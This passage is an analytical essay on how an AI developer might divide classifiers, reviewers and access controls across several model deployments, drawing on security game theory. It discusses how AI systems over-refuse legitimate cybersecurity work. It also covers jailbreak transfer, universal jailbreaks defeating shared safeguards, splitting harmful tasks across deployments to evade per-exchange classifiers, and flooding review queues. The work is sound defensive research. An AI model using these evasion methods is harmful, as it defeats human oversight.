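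*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calculates how hard it is for attackers to find profitable targets. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is viable, meaning that the attack would work and the attacker could make money from it. If attackers need one success in every twenty attempts to make a profit, they have to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. In the figures Herley uses for mammograms, a positive result is only about 14 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. Attackers can look for stronger signs, but they will then miss most of the viable targets. They also need many past victims to learn which signs to look for.

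Breaking in is often easier than making money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords also has to recruit people who will receive the money and forward it through irreversible transfers. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that when an attack takes separate effort for each victim, the attacker needs victims whose value is both visible and far above average. So if a developer's model runs in thousands of small customer applications, and outsiders can't tell which few can reach valuable files, most of the others may never face a serious attack. Deployment A doesn't have this protection, because its value is large and easy to see.

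AI may be making it much easier to find viable targets. One criminal in Anthropic's report used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and scan them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. However, Anthropic found that people still made most of the decisions about which targets to attack and how to make money from them, so part of the effort that Herley describes remains.

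The argument also applies only to attackers who want a profit. Herley points out that someone who wants a celebrity's password or a defaced website has succeeded as soon as they get in. A person looking for help with a weapon doesn't have to recover the cost of the search either. Even for criminals, the argument fails when attacks cost almost nothing, and trying a published jailbreak costs very little. A developer can therefore rely on attackers' costs to protect many small deployments from fraud, but not to protect A from someone who wants to cause a disaster.

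### When each developer defends only itself

Two defenders who each care only about their own target may get into a security race, as the previous section described. Bier finds that the waste from such a race can grow without limit as the number of defenders rises. Suppose ten developers each have one deployment like B, where a successful attack causes a loss of 16 and each unit of protection again costs 1. One attacker will strike the least protected deployment, choosing at random if there is a tie.

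If the ten developers acted together and bought whole units, they would do best to buy none, for a total expected cost of 16. Buying one unit each would cut the expected loss to 8 but cost 10, for a total of 18. A developer deciding alone, however, faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 16, an expected loss of 1.6, and can shift that risk to the others by spending 1. Once all ten have bought a unit, none can safely give it up, because the only unprotected developer would be sure to face the attack. The same risk can keep all ten at four units each, where they spend 40 in total to guard against a loss of 16.

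Mathews and Lowenberg call this a deterrence race and cite laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt in which participants overinvested. The calculation for the ten developers assumes that the attacker always strikes one of them and that they bear all the harm. If more protection makes the attacker give up, the race does some good. If most of the harm falls on the public, developers may still spend too little overall, however hard they compete to avoid being the weakest. The argument shows only that a developer overvalues diverting an attacker to someone else.

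Developers have the opposite incentive when a defence helps everyone. Bier's example is computer security that stops a virus from spreading to other people's machines. Each user can benefit from the others' precautions without paying for any, so together they spend too little. Suppose a report on an attacker's methods costs one developer 2 to prepare and saves each of the ten developers 0.5. The group would gain 3, but the developer that wrote the report would lose 1.5.

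Sharing can also bring attackers back. Suppose a developer has spent six units and an attacker has left for a rival's model, where it expects to gain 4. If the developer shares a report that helps the rival halve the attacker's expected gain there to 2, the attacker returns and the developer loses 4 until it spends three more units. Total harm falls from 4 to 2 only after both have improved their defences.

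Even so, Anthropic shares details such as attackers' web domains and account names, and its investigation of the operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers. Axios reports that OpenAI recognised a group in one of Anthropic's threat reports as one it had already disrupted. Developers may get something in return for sharing, such as goodwill from governments or reports from rivals.

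Bier mentions two remedies that other researchers have studied: binding agreements, which can require everyone to contribute, and insurance, which can coordinate defenders who would otherwise leave the work to others. An insurer that covered many AI developers would gain nothing when an attack moved from one customer to another, so it would have reason to reward measures that make attackers give up. Neither remedy would help much with open-weight models, because no company can close the account of someone who runs a model on their own computer.

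## Shared defences and attacks on several deployments at once

The example so far assumes that protecting one deployment does nothing for the others and that an attack hits one deployment at a time. Neither assumption fits AI deployments well. Fable and Mythos run on the same model, so a new way around the model's own refusals may work on both. Several deployments can also share a classifier or a review team, and an attacker can target more than one deployment at once.

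Sharing staff between deployments is enough to break the first assumption. Suppose a team can review 100 flags a day and A normally produces 50. If an attacker misuses C heavily enough to add 350 more, and the team picks flags at random, each flag from A has a one-in-four chance of review. Misusing C therefore weakens the monitoring of A. The developer could prevent this by reserving half the team's time for A.

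### What a shared defence is worth

Powell also studied a defender who can spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. An AI developer could similarly train the base model to refuse more reliably, run one classifier across all its deployments, or pay investigators to close an attacker's accounts everywhere.

*Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* (2012) treats such a defence as an outer layer, which the attacker has to get through before reaching the protection around each target. If the two layers fail independently, their chances of failure multiply. Write *k* for the number of times the shared layer halves the chance of success, and $x_i$ for the units spent on deployment *i* alone. The attacker's best expected gain is then

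$$2^{-k}\,\max_i\left(L_i\,2^{-x_i}\right).$$

The shared layer reduces every deployment's expected loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one the attacker prefers. The developer should still use its separate units to even out expected losses across deployments, as in the minmax allocation.

With four units on A, two on B and none on C, the expected loss is 4 at each deployment. The developer would need three more units to halve all three losses by protecting each deployment separately. A shared measure with the same effect is therefore worth using if it takes less than three units.

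The limit falls as the developer adds more shared protection. To reach an expected loss of 2 with separate units alone, A needs five units, B three and C one. The first shared halving replaces one unit on each. After that C needs nothing more, so the second and third replace only two units each, and any further ones each replace a single unit on A. A developer with only six units in total would leave C unprotected anyway, so even the first shared halving would replace only two units, and the developer should spend less than two units on it.

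*Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets* (Hausken, 2019) finds similar limits in a model where both sides choose their efforts at the same time. One example is a museum that can hire specialist guards for different kinds of item or a general guard for everything. The defender buys no general protection if a unit of it costs at least as much as buying one unit of special protection for each asset. If general protection costs no more than the cheaper special kind, the defender buys only general protection. At prices in between, it buys general protection and adds special protection for the asset that is cheaper to protect.

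The same limits apply to the attacker in Hausken's model. A universal jailbreak is worth looking for if finding it takes less work than finding separate jailbreaks for all the deployments, even if it takes much more work than any single one.

Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, point out that public agencies find it easier to choose which targets to strengthen than to compare strengthening them with making it harder to smuggle weapons across a border. When the paper's model was applied to critical assets in Wisconsin, its best plan was in some cases substantially better than the historical budget. The model covers natural disasters as well as attacks. Similarly, a shared guardrail on AI also stops careless misuse on deployments that no determined attacker would target.

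Sharing a classifier may save less than it seems to, because the developer builds it only once but still pays for computing on every exchange it checks. A single blocking threshold may also be too strict for vetted specialists or too loose for the public. Giving Fable and Mythos the same blocking rules, for example, would defeat much of the purpose of offering both.

### When the shared layer fails

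Suppose the developer keeps its original six units and adds a shared layer that halves the expected loss from an attack twice, from 4 to 1 at each of the three deployments. If someone then found a universal jailbreak that defeats the shared layer, the expected loss would return to 4 at each deployment. An attacker who strikes all three would cause a total expected loss of 12 instead of 3.

The loss only goes back to 4, because the separate units on A and B still work. A developer that had used shared protection in place of those units would lose more. In the next table, a shared halving takes only one unit, the same as a separate one, and the developer has six units in all. The attacker strikes once and knows whether the shared layer works.

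| Shared halvings | Separate units on A, B and C | Loss while the shared layer works | Loss once it fails | Better than no sharing if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 8 | 33% |
| 4 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 16 | 20% |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 64 | 5% |

The last plan, with six shared halvings, is never a good choice. It does no better than the plan with four, because A is still the best target at an expected loss of 1, and it leaves A with no defences of its own if the shared layer fails. If the shared layer has a 20% chance of failing, the best of these plans has two shared halvings and an average loss of 3.2.

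A developer that judged these plans by ordinary test results would probably rely too much on shared defences. The tests would show a loss of 1 for each of the last two plans, and the difference between them would appear only after the shared layer had failed. Testers would have to switch off the shared layer and attack what remained to find that difference beforehand.

### How often attacks transfer

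Deployments can also fail together without sharing a classifier, if a jailbreak found on one model works on another. Researchers call this transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early tests in which prompts developed against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 45% of the time on Claude-1 and GPT-4, and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. It also examines whether defenders can use transfer by trying a request on small draft models before it reaches the large one.

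*GUARD* (2025) measured how often jailbreaks made for one model worked on another, using several older models. Jailbreaks from its own testing system succeeded more than 60% of the time in every pairing, and reached 81.8% between Vicuna-13B and LongChat-7B. Those from PAIR, an earlier testing system, transferred less well, succeeding 27.8% of the time on GPT-3.5. So the transfer rate depends on the jailbreak as well as on the two models.

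Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. If that holds for commercial systems, two deployments of one model should be especially likely to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, and giving them different names, instructions or tools may do little to prevent this.

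They also found that training the first model on the second's answers to harmless prompts raised the transfer rate. This gives a developer another reason to stop people from copying its model. Even if a copy is useless as a competing product, attackers could use it to practise attacks where the developer can't monitor them.

None of these rates measures how often a jailbreak would transfer between two current deployments with separate production classifiers. Transfer may be less common between them because the old models lacked today's safeguards, or more common because two deployments of one model are more alike than Vicuna and GPT-4. A developer could measure its own rate by replaying every successful jailbreak from one deployment on all the others, which would take little work compared with finding the jailbreaks.

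### When varied defences are worth their extra cost

Suppose the developer already has four units on A and two on B, and wants two more halvings at all three deployments. A shared layer would take two units per halving, or four in total. Three separately designed layers would take six. As long as the defences work, both options reduce the expected loss to 1 at each deployment.

Now an attacker finds a jailbreak that defeats the new layer at one deployment and tries it on all three. Let *τ* be the chance that it also works at each of the others. The total expected loss is

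$$4+2\left[4\tau+(1-\tau)\right]=6+6\tau .$$

With a shared layer, *τ* is 1 and the loss is 12. Separate layers therefore save 6(1 − *τ*) if such a jailbreak turns up. If each unit of protection costs as much as a loss of 1, separate layers have to save at least 2 on average to be worth the extra money.

| Chance that the jailbreak transfers | Expected loss from the three attacks | Separate layers are worth it if the chance of a jailbreak is above |
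|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 33% |
| 28% | 7.7 | 46% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 83% |
| 82% | 10.9 | Never |

The last three rates are roughly those in *GUARD*, used here only to show the range. Above a transfer rate of two-thirds, separate layers aren't worth their price even if a jailbreak is certain. Three classifiers trained on the same data could easily exceed that rate, and the developer would then be paying for layers that differ little in practice. It would do better to vary whatever makes the classifiers fail together, such as the training data, the underlying model, or whether they check text or the model's internal activity.

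The calculation assumes that the attacker has time to find only one jailbreak. If many people are searching, separate layers give them more flaws to find. Suppose each layer has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one deployment is exposed is then 10% with a shared layer and 27% with three separate layers. An attacker who needs only one deployment, and can tell which layer has failed, causes an expected loss of 1.8 against separate layers and 1.3 against the shared one.

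Separate layers cost more than a shared one and perform worse against an attacker who will exploit whichever deployment is open. If the attacker strikes all three deployments, the average loss is 3.9 with either design, but separate layers cut the chance that all three fail at once from one in ten to one in a thousand. That reduction matters only if three simultaneous failures are worse than three failures at different times.

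Simultaneous failures may well be worse than the same number of separate ones. One large incident can overwhelm the people responding to it, or force the developer to shut down every deployment at once. If three simultaneous failures caused an extra loss of *E*, separate layers would save about 0.1*E* on average. They would still require the same two extra units, so they would be worthwhile once *E* was above about 20.

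Shared layers are also easier to repair. When a developer fixes a flaw in a shared classifier, the fix covers every deployment that uses it. If each deployment has its own classifier, the developer has to find out which ones have the flaw and fix them separately. A universal jailbreak that is fixed quickly may therefore do less harm than several separate jailbreaks that take longer to fix.

### Losses that don't add up

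The total of 12 assumes that the combined harm from three successful attacks equals the sum of their separate harms. The harms may overlap. If an attacker gets the same dangerous instructions from A and B, the second copy adds little. The harms may also compound, for example if one deployment helps an attacker break into a company and another helps them find the most damaging thing to do there.

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, show how much a plan can change when the loss from attacking several targets together differs from the sum of the separate losses. In their example, the targets are nodes in a network of 20, and a connected group of nodes is worth the square of its size, so the whole network is worth 400. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone reduces the value by 39, but removing both leaves two separate groups of nine,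 worth 81 each, for a loss of 238. Removing node 3 or node 4 alone causes a loss of 75, and removing both causes a loss of 142, slightly less than the sum.

The defender can protect one of these two pairs. If it adds up the separate losses, it gets 78 for nodes 1 and 2 and 150 for the other pair, so it protects nodes 1 and 2 only 34% of the time. With the true losses, it should protect them 63% of the time. An attacker who noticed the mistake would strike nodes 1 and 2, for an expected loss of about 157. The correct plan limits the expected loss to about 89.

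Wang and Shroff describe each group of targets by the extra loss that its members cause together. For a pair, this is

$$\Delta_{12}=B(\{1,2\})-B(\{1\})-B(\{2\}),$$

where *B* is the attacker's benefit. It is 160 for nodes 1 and 2 and −8 for nodes 3 and 4. Any group whose extra loss is zero drops out of their calculation, so a defender needs to list only the groups that interact.

Splitting a task among deployments is an extreme case of compounding. Suppose an attacker can combine one piece of work from B with another from C to cause a loss of 64, as much as a successful attack on A. Both attacks have to succeed. Under the minmax allocation, the attack on B succeeds a quarter of the time and the attack on C always does, so the expected loss is 16, although the developer thought it had limited the loss to 4.

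The developer can treat the combination as a fourth target, where a unit on B counts the same as a unit on C. The best plan is then three units on A, three on B and none on C, which holds the expected loss to 8. Recognising that B is part of a more valuable target halves the loss, though the same budget can't bring it back to 4.

This remedy works only if protection at B makes the piece harder to obtain. If each piece looks harmless, a classifier that checks one exchange at a time may pass both, however strict it is about dangerous requests. Anthropic's testers exploited a similar weakness when they scattered a request through a codebase. To catch an attack split this way, the developer needs a monitor that tracks activity across deployments and links accounts belonging to the same person. Separate monitors can't do this however much the developer spends on them, so here a shared defence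 may be worth more than the units it replaces. It still fails if the attacker prevents the accounts from being linked or gets one piece from another company's model.

Calculating the best plan also becomes harder when attackers can strike several targets. The number of ways to assign guards can grow exponentially with the number of targets. Wang and Shroff prove that the whole game can be solved quickly if and only if a simpler task can be, which is to find the single best assignment of guards when every target and interacting group of targets has a fixed weight. If losses from different targets add together and the defender can cover any *k* targets, the best assignment covers the *k* with the highest weights. The task is also manageable for some tree-shaped and sparse networks. In other cases it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

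Most developers will run short of data before they run short of computing power. Three deployments form only seven possible groups of targets. Twenty deployments form 1,350 if an attacker can strike up to three at once, and a computer could handle that easily. But someone would have to estimate the loss for each group, when even the losses for single deployments are largely guesswork. It is more realistic to look for the few groups in which a joint attack would do far more harm than the sum of the individual losses, and to assume that losses in the other groups simply add up.

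### Several kinds of protection

An attacker may also have several routes into the same deployment, such as jailbreaking the model, passing vetting under a false identity or taking over an honest customer's account. A better classifier does little against the last two if vetted customers get a version with loose safeguards.

Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, study this problem in a relative of the Blotto game where each side has to keep to its budgets only on average. In one version, the defender holds a target only if it matches or beats the attacker on every type of resource, while the attacker needs to win on just one. If the defender has $X_t$ of resource type *t* and the attacker has $Y_t$, the outcome depends on the sum of the ratios:

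$$\alpha=\sum_t \frac{Y_t}{X_t} .$$

The defender keeps a share 1 − *α*/2 of the total value if *α* is at most 1, and 1/(2*α*) if *α* is greater than 1. A defender with twice the attacker's budget keeps 75% when there is one type of resource, but only 33% when there are three types and it has twice the attacker's budget in each. Going from one type to three is like tripling the attacker's budget, as in the all-or-nothing game from Paarporn and Marden.

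The defender gains most by improving the type of resource in which it is weakest relative to the attacker. For example, if the ratios of the attacker's resources to the defender's are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, doubling the defender's first resource raises its share from 33% to 50%, while doubling either of the others raises it only to 36%. If the defender has none of one type, it loses everything, however much it has of the others.

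In equilibrium, the attacker picks one type at random at each target it contests and ignores the rest, while the defender scales all its types up or down together. In this model, giving a deployment an excellent classifier and almost no identity checks would therefore be a poor use of money, even if another deployment had the opposite balance.

When both sides also choose how much of each type to buy, the defender's mix depends only on the attacker's costs. If a unit of each of the three types costs the attacker 1, 2 and 4 respectively, the defender buys them in the proportions 4 to 2 to 1. The defender's own costs affect how much it spends but not this mix, because the attacker concentrates on whatever is expensive for the defender, and the defender then needs more of that type. So as jailbreaks become cheaper to find relative to false identities, a developer in this position should shift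 its mix towards classifiers, even if identity checks cost it less than classifiers do.

The rule that the defender has to win on every type suits separate routes better than successive layers on one route, because an attacker who has to get past both a guardrail and a monitor doesn't win by defeating only one of them. Paarporn and colleagues also solve a version in which the types add together, each weighted by its effectiveness, so the defender can do without any one of them.

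The 2012 model by Golany and colleagues also lets different resources substitute for each other. It can be solved with linear programming, which is fast even for large problems. As long as some harm remains, there is a best plan in which only a few sites get more than one kind of resource, at most two sites if there are three kinds. If the defender gets more of one kind, it never has to take any of that kind away from a site. A developer that hires more reviewers may need to move its classifiers, but under these assumptions it can leave its existing reviewers where they are.

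## How much monitoring and blocking each deployment needs

A developer has to convert the running example's units of protection into computing, reviewers' time and refused requests. Most of these rise with traffic, but the danger of a concentrated attack doesn't necessarily, so two deployments of the same model can need very different amounts of monitoring.

### The computing cost of a classifier

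Screening exchanges in two stages, as Anthropic does, saves computing because only the suspicious ones reach the expensive second classifier. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

$$c=c_1+e\,c_2 .$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers use. In its first two-stage system, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the system averages 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that average because it runs on every exchange.

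The final system replaces the first stage with the probe mentioned earlier, which adds almost no computation because it reuses numbers the protected model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, which lowers the average to roughly 0.055.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious flaws found | Serious flaws per million test queries |
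|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 5 |

A flaw is serious here if it lets an attacker get answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

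Staging accounts for only part of the saving, since the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute to a third. Staging also saves less on deployments where many exchanges look suspicious. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, staging saves nothing once two-thirds of exchanges go on to the second. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage flags sensitive topics, whereas theirs flags jailbreak attempts. On a deployment for biologists, a topic filter might send nearly everything to the second stage, in which case the developer would do better to run the second stage alone.

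A developer can also use the formula to find where checking more than the standard share of exchanges would add little computation. Suppose one deployment handles 10 million exchanges a day and another handles 100,000. At 5.5%, the second stage runs about 550,000 times a day on the large deployment and 5,500 times on the small one. Running it on every exchange of the small deployment would increase the total number of runs by only 17%. If the small deployment is the more dangerous one, this is probably worth doing, because an attack that evades the probe would still have to get past the second stage.

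### How much the tests prove

The final system has the lowest rate of serious flaws, but that rate is imprecise because testers found only one. If flaws turn up independently at a constant rate, and the final system's true rate were the same as the two-stage system's, testers would still have found at most one flaw in the same number of attempts about 48% of the time. If its true rate were the same as the original design's, this would have happened about 12% of the time.

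The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking guides and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made testers more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement. The classifiers also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much in their first comparison, because earlier research found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

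The bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system that matched an unprotected model's detail on every question. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The bounty testers also found none in the final system, but given what the experts found, this is weak evidence that none exists. All eight questions concern weapons of mass destruction, so the results don't show how well similar classifiers would stop hacking.

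How much refusals have fallen depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% with its first generation of classifiers to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the fall about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage system that preceded it.

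The 0.05% rate is an average over the traffic of a general-purpose model. In a separate test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The rate could therefore be much higher in a deployment for chemists, and a developer would have to measure it there before planning reviews.

Attacks that get past a classifier may be less useful to the attacker. Two jailbreaks that scattered and disguised requests cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Making attackers disguise their requests more heavily may therefore reduce the harm from a successful attack as well as its chance of success. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

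None of these tests measures what share of real attacks the classifier would catch in production. A developer has to estimate that share separately, and the 90% in the next example is an assumption.

### How many flags reviewers would have to read

Suppose that a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and 90% of attacks, and that each attack is a single exchange. The large deployment gets 10 attacks a day and the small one gets 50.

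| | Large deployment | Small deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges a day | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks a day | 10 | 50 |
| False flags | 5,000 | 50 |
| Attacks flagged | 9 | 45 |
| Flags to read for each attack found | 557 | 2.1 |

If a reviewer can read 100 flags a day, the small deployment needs one reviewer, who will find 45 attacks. The large deployment needs 50 reviewers to find nine attacks. A reviewer therefore prevents more harm at the large deployment only if an attack there does over 260 times as much damage as an attack on the small one.

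The large deployment still needs protection, but automatic blocking suits it better, since a block doesn't need a reviewer. The developer can also have reviewers look at accounts instead of individual exchanges. If each of 500,000 harmless users sends 20 exchanges a day and false flags occur at random, only about 24 users will get two or more flags. An attacker who sends 20 harmful exchanges will get about 18 flags.

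In practice, false flags don't fall at random. A toxicologist, for example, may set off the monitor every day, so the list of accounts would be longer than 24. Reviewing only accounts that are flagged repeatedly also misses someone who needs a single answer or spreads requests over many accounts, but it would still leave far less to read than 5,000 flags a day.

### A lower threshold where attacks concentrate

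A monitor scores each exchange and flags those above a threshold. Suppose lowering the threshold raises attack detection from 90% to 98% but flags 0.5% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.05%. On the small deployment, this would find four more attacks a day and add 450 false flags, which four or five more reviewers could handle. The large deployment would need 450 more reviewers to find less than one extra attack a day.

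The same score implies a different probability of attack on each deployment. Before anyone looks at the content, an exchange has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attack on the small deployment and a 1 in a million chance on the large one. If the developer reviews any exchange with at least a 1% chance of being an attack, a warning sign has to be about 20 times as common in attacks as in harmless exchanges to trigger a review on the small deployment, and about 10,000 times as common on the large one. The attackers Herley describes had the same difficulty when they looked for a few profitable victims among millions of people.

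Where attacks concentrate, each reviewer finds more of them, so a lower threshold for review is worthwhile. The developer can send exchanges to a reviewer at a fairly low score and block them automatically only at a much higher one. This disrupts legitimate users much less than blocking every exchange sent for review.

### Flooding the review queue

A lower threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to create false flags. The small deployment's reviewer can read 100 flags a day and normally gets 95. An attacker who adds ten suspicious-looking but harmless requests a day makes the backlog grow by five flags a day. After 20 days, each new flag waits a full day for review.

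*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a defender could withstand such an attack, using a program for managing alerts about possible intrusions that was designed with the US Army Research Laboratory. In the simulation, about 1,919 alerts arrive in a normal hour, and the regular analysts can clear at most 1,920. The program can also schedule up to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks to keep the wait for an inspection under four hours.

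The researchers trained an attacker to send extra alerts at the worst moments. It had full information about the backlog and the defender's remaining inspections. When the attacker could send no more alerts than the defender had extra inspections, it failed, even with no daily limit on its alerts. The wait never passed three hours in 500 simulated fortnights and was two hours or less 97% of the time. With 10% more alerts, even an attacker with a daily limit kept the wait above four hours 22% of the time, because the defender eventually ran out of extra inspections.

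The attacker could also exploit a flaw in the program's design. The program could order extra inspections only in blocks of 60, and its designers had assumed that extra alerts would come in blocks of 60 too. An attacker who sent alerts in blocks of 30 got the program to waste inspections until none were left, and then pushed the wait above four hours 12% of the time. After Shah and colleagues retrained the program against this attack, the wait stayed at two hours or less 95% of the time. Smaller blocks didn't defeat the retrained program either.

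A much simpler rule also did fairly well. Whenever the backlog exceeds a set limit, the rule adds enough inspections to remove the excess. In the simulation, waits sometimes exceeded three hours but never four. Shah and colleagues suggest that people may trust such a rule more readily than a trained program they can't interpret.

The simulation measures delay, so it doesn't show whether a real intrusion would go unnoticed while analysts were busy. It also compares the two sides by counting alerts and inspections, but on an AI deployment a suspicious request may take seconds to send and minutes to review, so attackers can probably trigger more flags than the developer can review. A developer could reduce this advantage by reading one or two flags per account and suspending accounts that set off many. Attackers would then have to keep opening new accounts, and opening an account takes more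 effort than sending a request.

### A different threshold for each target

The review example took the number of attacks at each deployment as given, but attackers may respond to the thresholds. *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015) works out how to set thresholds when they do. Spear phishing means sending malicious emails to carefully chosen people. An email filter scores each message and delivers those below a threshold, which can differ between employees. A stricter threshold lets fewer malicious emails through but blocks more harmless ones. The attacker sees the thresholds and emails the few employees through whom it expects to do the most damage, since sending the same email to everyone would alert the defender.

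The model carries over to deployments. Let $f_i$ be the chance that the filter at deployment *i* misses an attack, and $\mathrm{FP}(f_i)$ the share of harmless requests it blocks at that setting. $N_i$ is the loss from careless misuse if the filter misses all of it, and $C_i$ is the cost of blocking every harmless request. With one strategic attack, the developer minimises

$$\max_i\,(f_i L_i)+\sum_i\left[f_i N_i+\mathrm{FP}(f_i)\,C_i\right].$$

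As in the levelling procedure, the developer tightens filters until no deployment's expected loss from a strategic attack is above a common level. If careless misuse alone justifies a filter strict enough to bring a deployment below that level, the developer leaves the filter as it is. However, it may leave an attacked deployment above the level if a stricter filter would cause more loss than it prevented. The developer can find the best thresholds for any level with a short calculation, so it only has to search for the best level. The method also works when the attacker strikes several targets.

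In the running example, suppose there is no budget limit and no careless misuse. At each deployment, the first halving of the miss rate blocks legitimate use worth 0.2, and each further halving blocks twice as much as the one before. Lowering the level from 8 to 4 requires a fourth halving at A, which blocks 1.6, and a second at B, which blocks 0.4. The developer loses 2 in legitimate use and saves 4. Lowering the level from 4 to 2 would lose 4.2 and save only 2. The best level is therefore 4, with four halvings at A, two at B and none at C. This is the minmax allocation, but the legitimate use lost to false blocks now determines where the developer stops.

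Now suppose B becomes so popular that blocking there costs ten times as much. The best level rises to about 6.7. The miss rate rises from 25% to 42% at B and from 6% to 10% at A, although nothing about A has changed. The developer loosens A's filter because the attacker can now get 6.7 at B, so a stricter filter at A would block more legitimate users without preventing any harm. A team that set A's threshold using only A's figures wouldn't know to loosen it.

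The method also applies to C's careless users, whom the earlier model ignored. If their misuse would cause a loss of 0.8 without a filter, the best filter at C with the original costs halves the miss rate once. The expected loss from a strategic attack there is then 2, below the level of 4.

Laszka and colleagues tested their thresholds on two real datasets and found that they led to lower losses than thresholds that ignored the attacker's choice. *Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) extended the approach to attackers who plan a sequence of emails, and its thresholds also did better than two existing methods. Both papers assume that the defender knows the filter's tradeoff between missed attacks and false blocks, but a new jailbreak can suddenly change that tradeoff for an AI classifier.

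A defender could also vary the threshold at random. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) describes research suggesting that this may force a strategic attacker to design less efficient attacks. On a public AI model, attackers could get around this by retrying, as they could with random checks. Keeping each account's threshold fixed for a few weeks would stop simple retries but not an attacker with many accounts.

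### What refusals cost legitimate users

To use Laszka and colleagues' method, a developer has to put a price on blocking harmless requests. If each false block costs $1 in lost work and goodwill, a false-block rate of 0.05% on 10 million exchanges a day costs about $1.8 million a year. A rate of 0.38% would cost about $14 million. A specialist deployment has fewer exchanges, but each false block may cost far more if it stops the work the customer bought the model to do.

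Cybersecurity is the hardest case, because defenders often need the same things as attackers. For example, a company that has repaired a published vulnerability may want to test the repair by attacking its own system. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.5's default safeguards flagged a request for help with this kind of test as a possible risk. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

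OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% when OpenAI removed the external safeguards for approved users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

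The external safeguards made almost no difference for these requests because the model itself refused nearly all of them. A developer that loosened only its classifier would have helped these defenders very little. However, the figures come from OpenAI's own test, and attackers would want many of the same answers, so a low completion rate doesn't measure how much legitimate work was lost.

### Restricting who can use a deployment

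A developer can avoid some of this conflict by restricting who has access. This guardrail applies to the user instead of the request, so it changes who can attack as well as how easily they succeed. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity defenders, restricts access in tiers. An OpenAI help page described the tiers as follows in late November 2026.

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
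|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | Access to OpenAI's newest specialist model |

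Each tier's safeguards depend on the model as well as the customer. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the usual safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so approved defenders gain less on the newest general models. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding the earlier version of the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In November, OpenAI still described the number of participants as "thousands", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The number admitted is little help in judging how well the screening works, which would require knowing how many attackers applied, how many OpenAI turned down and how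 many approved accounts were later misused.

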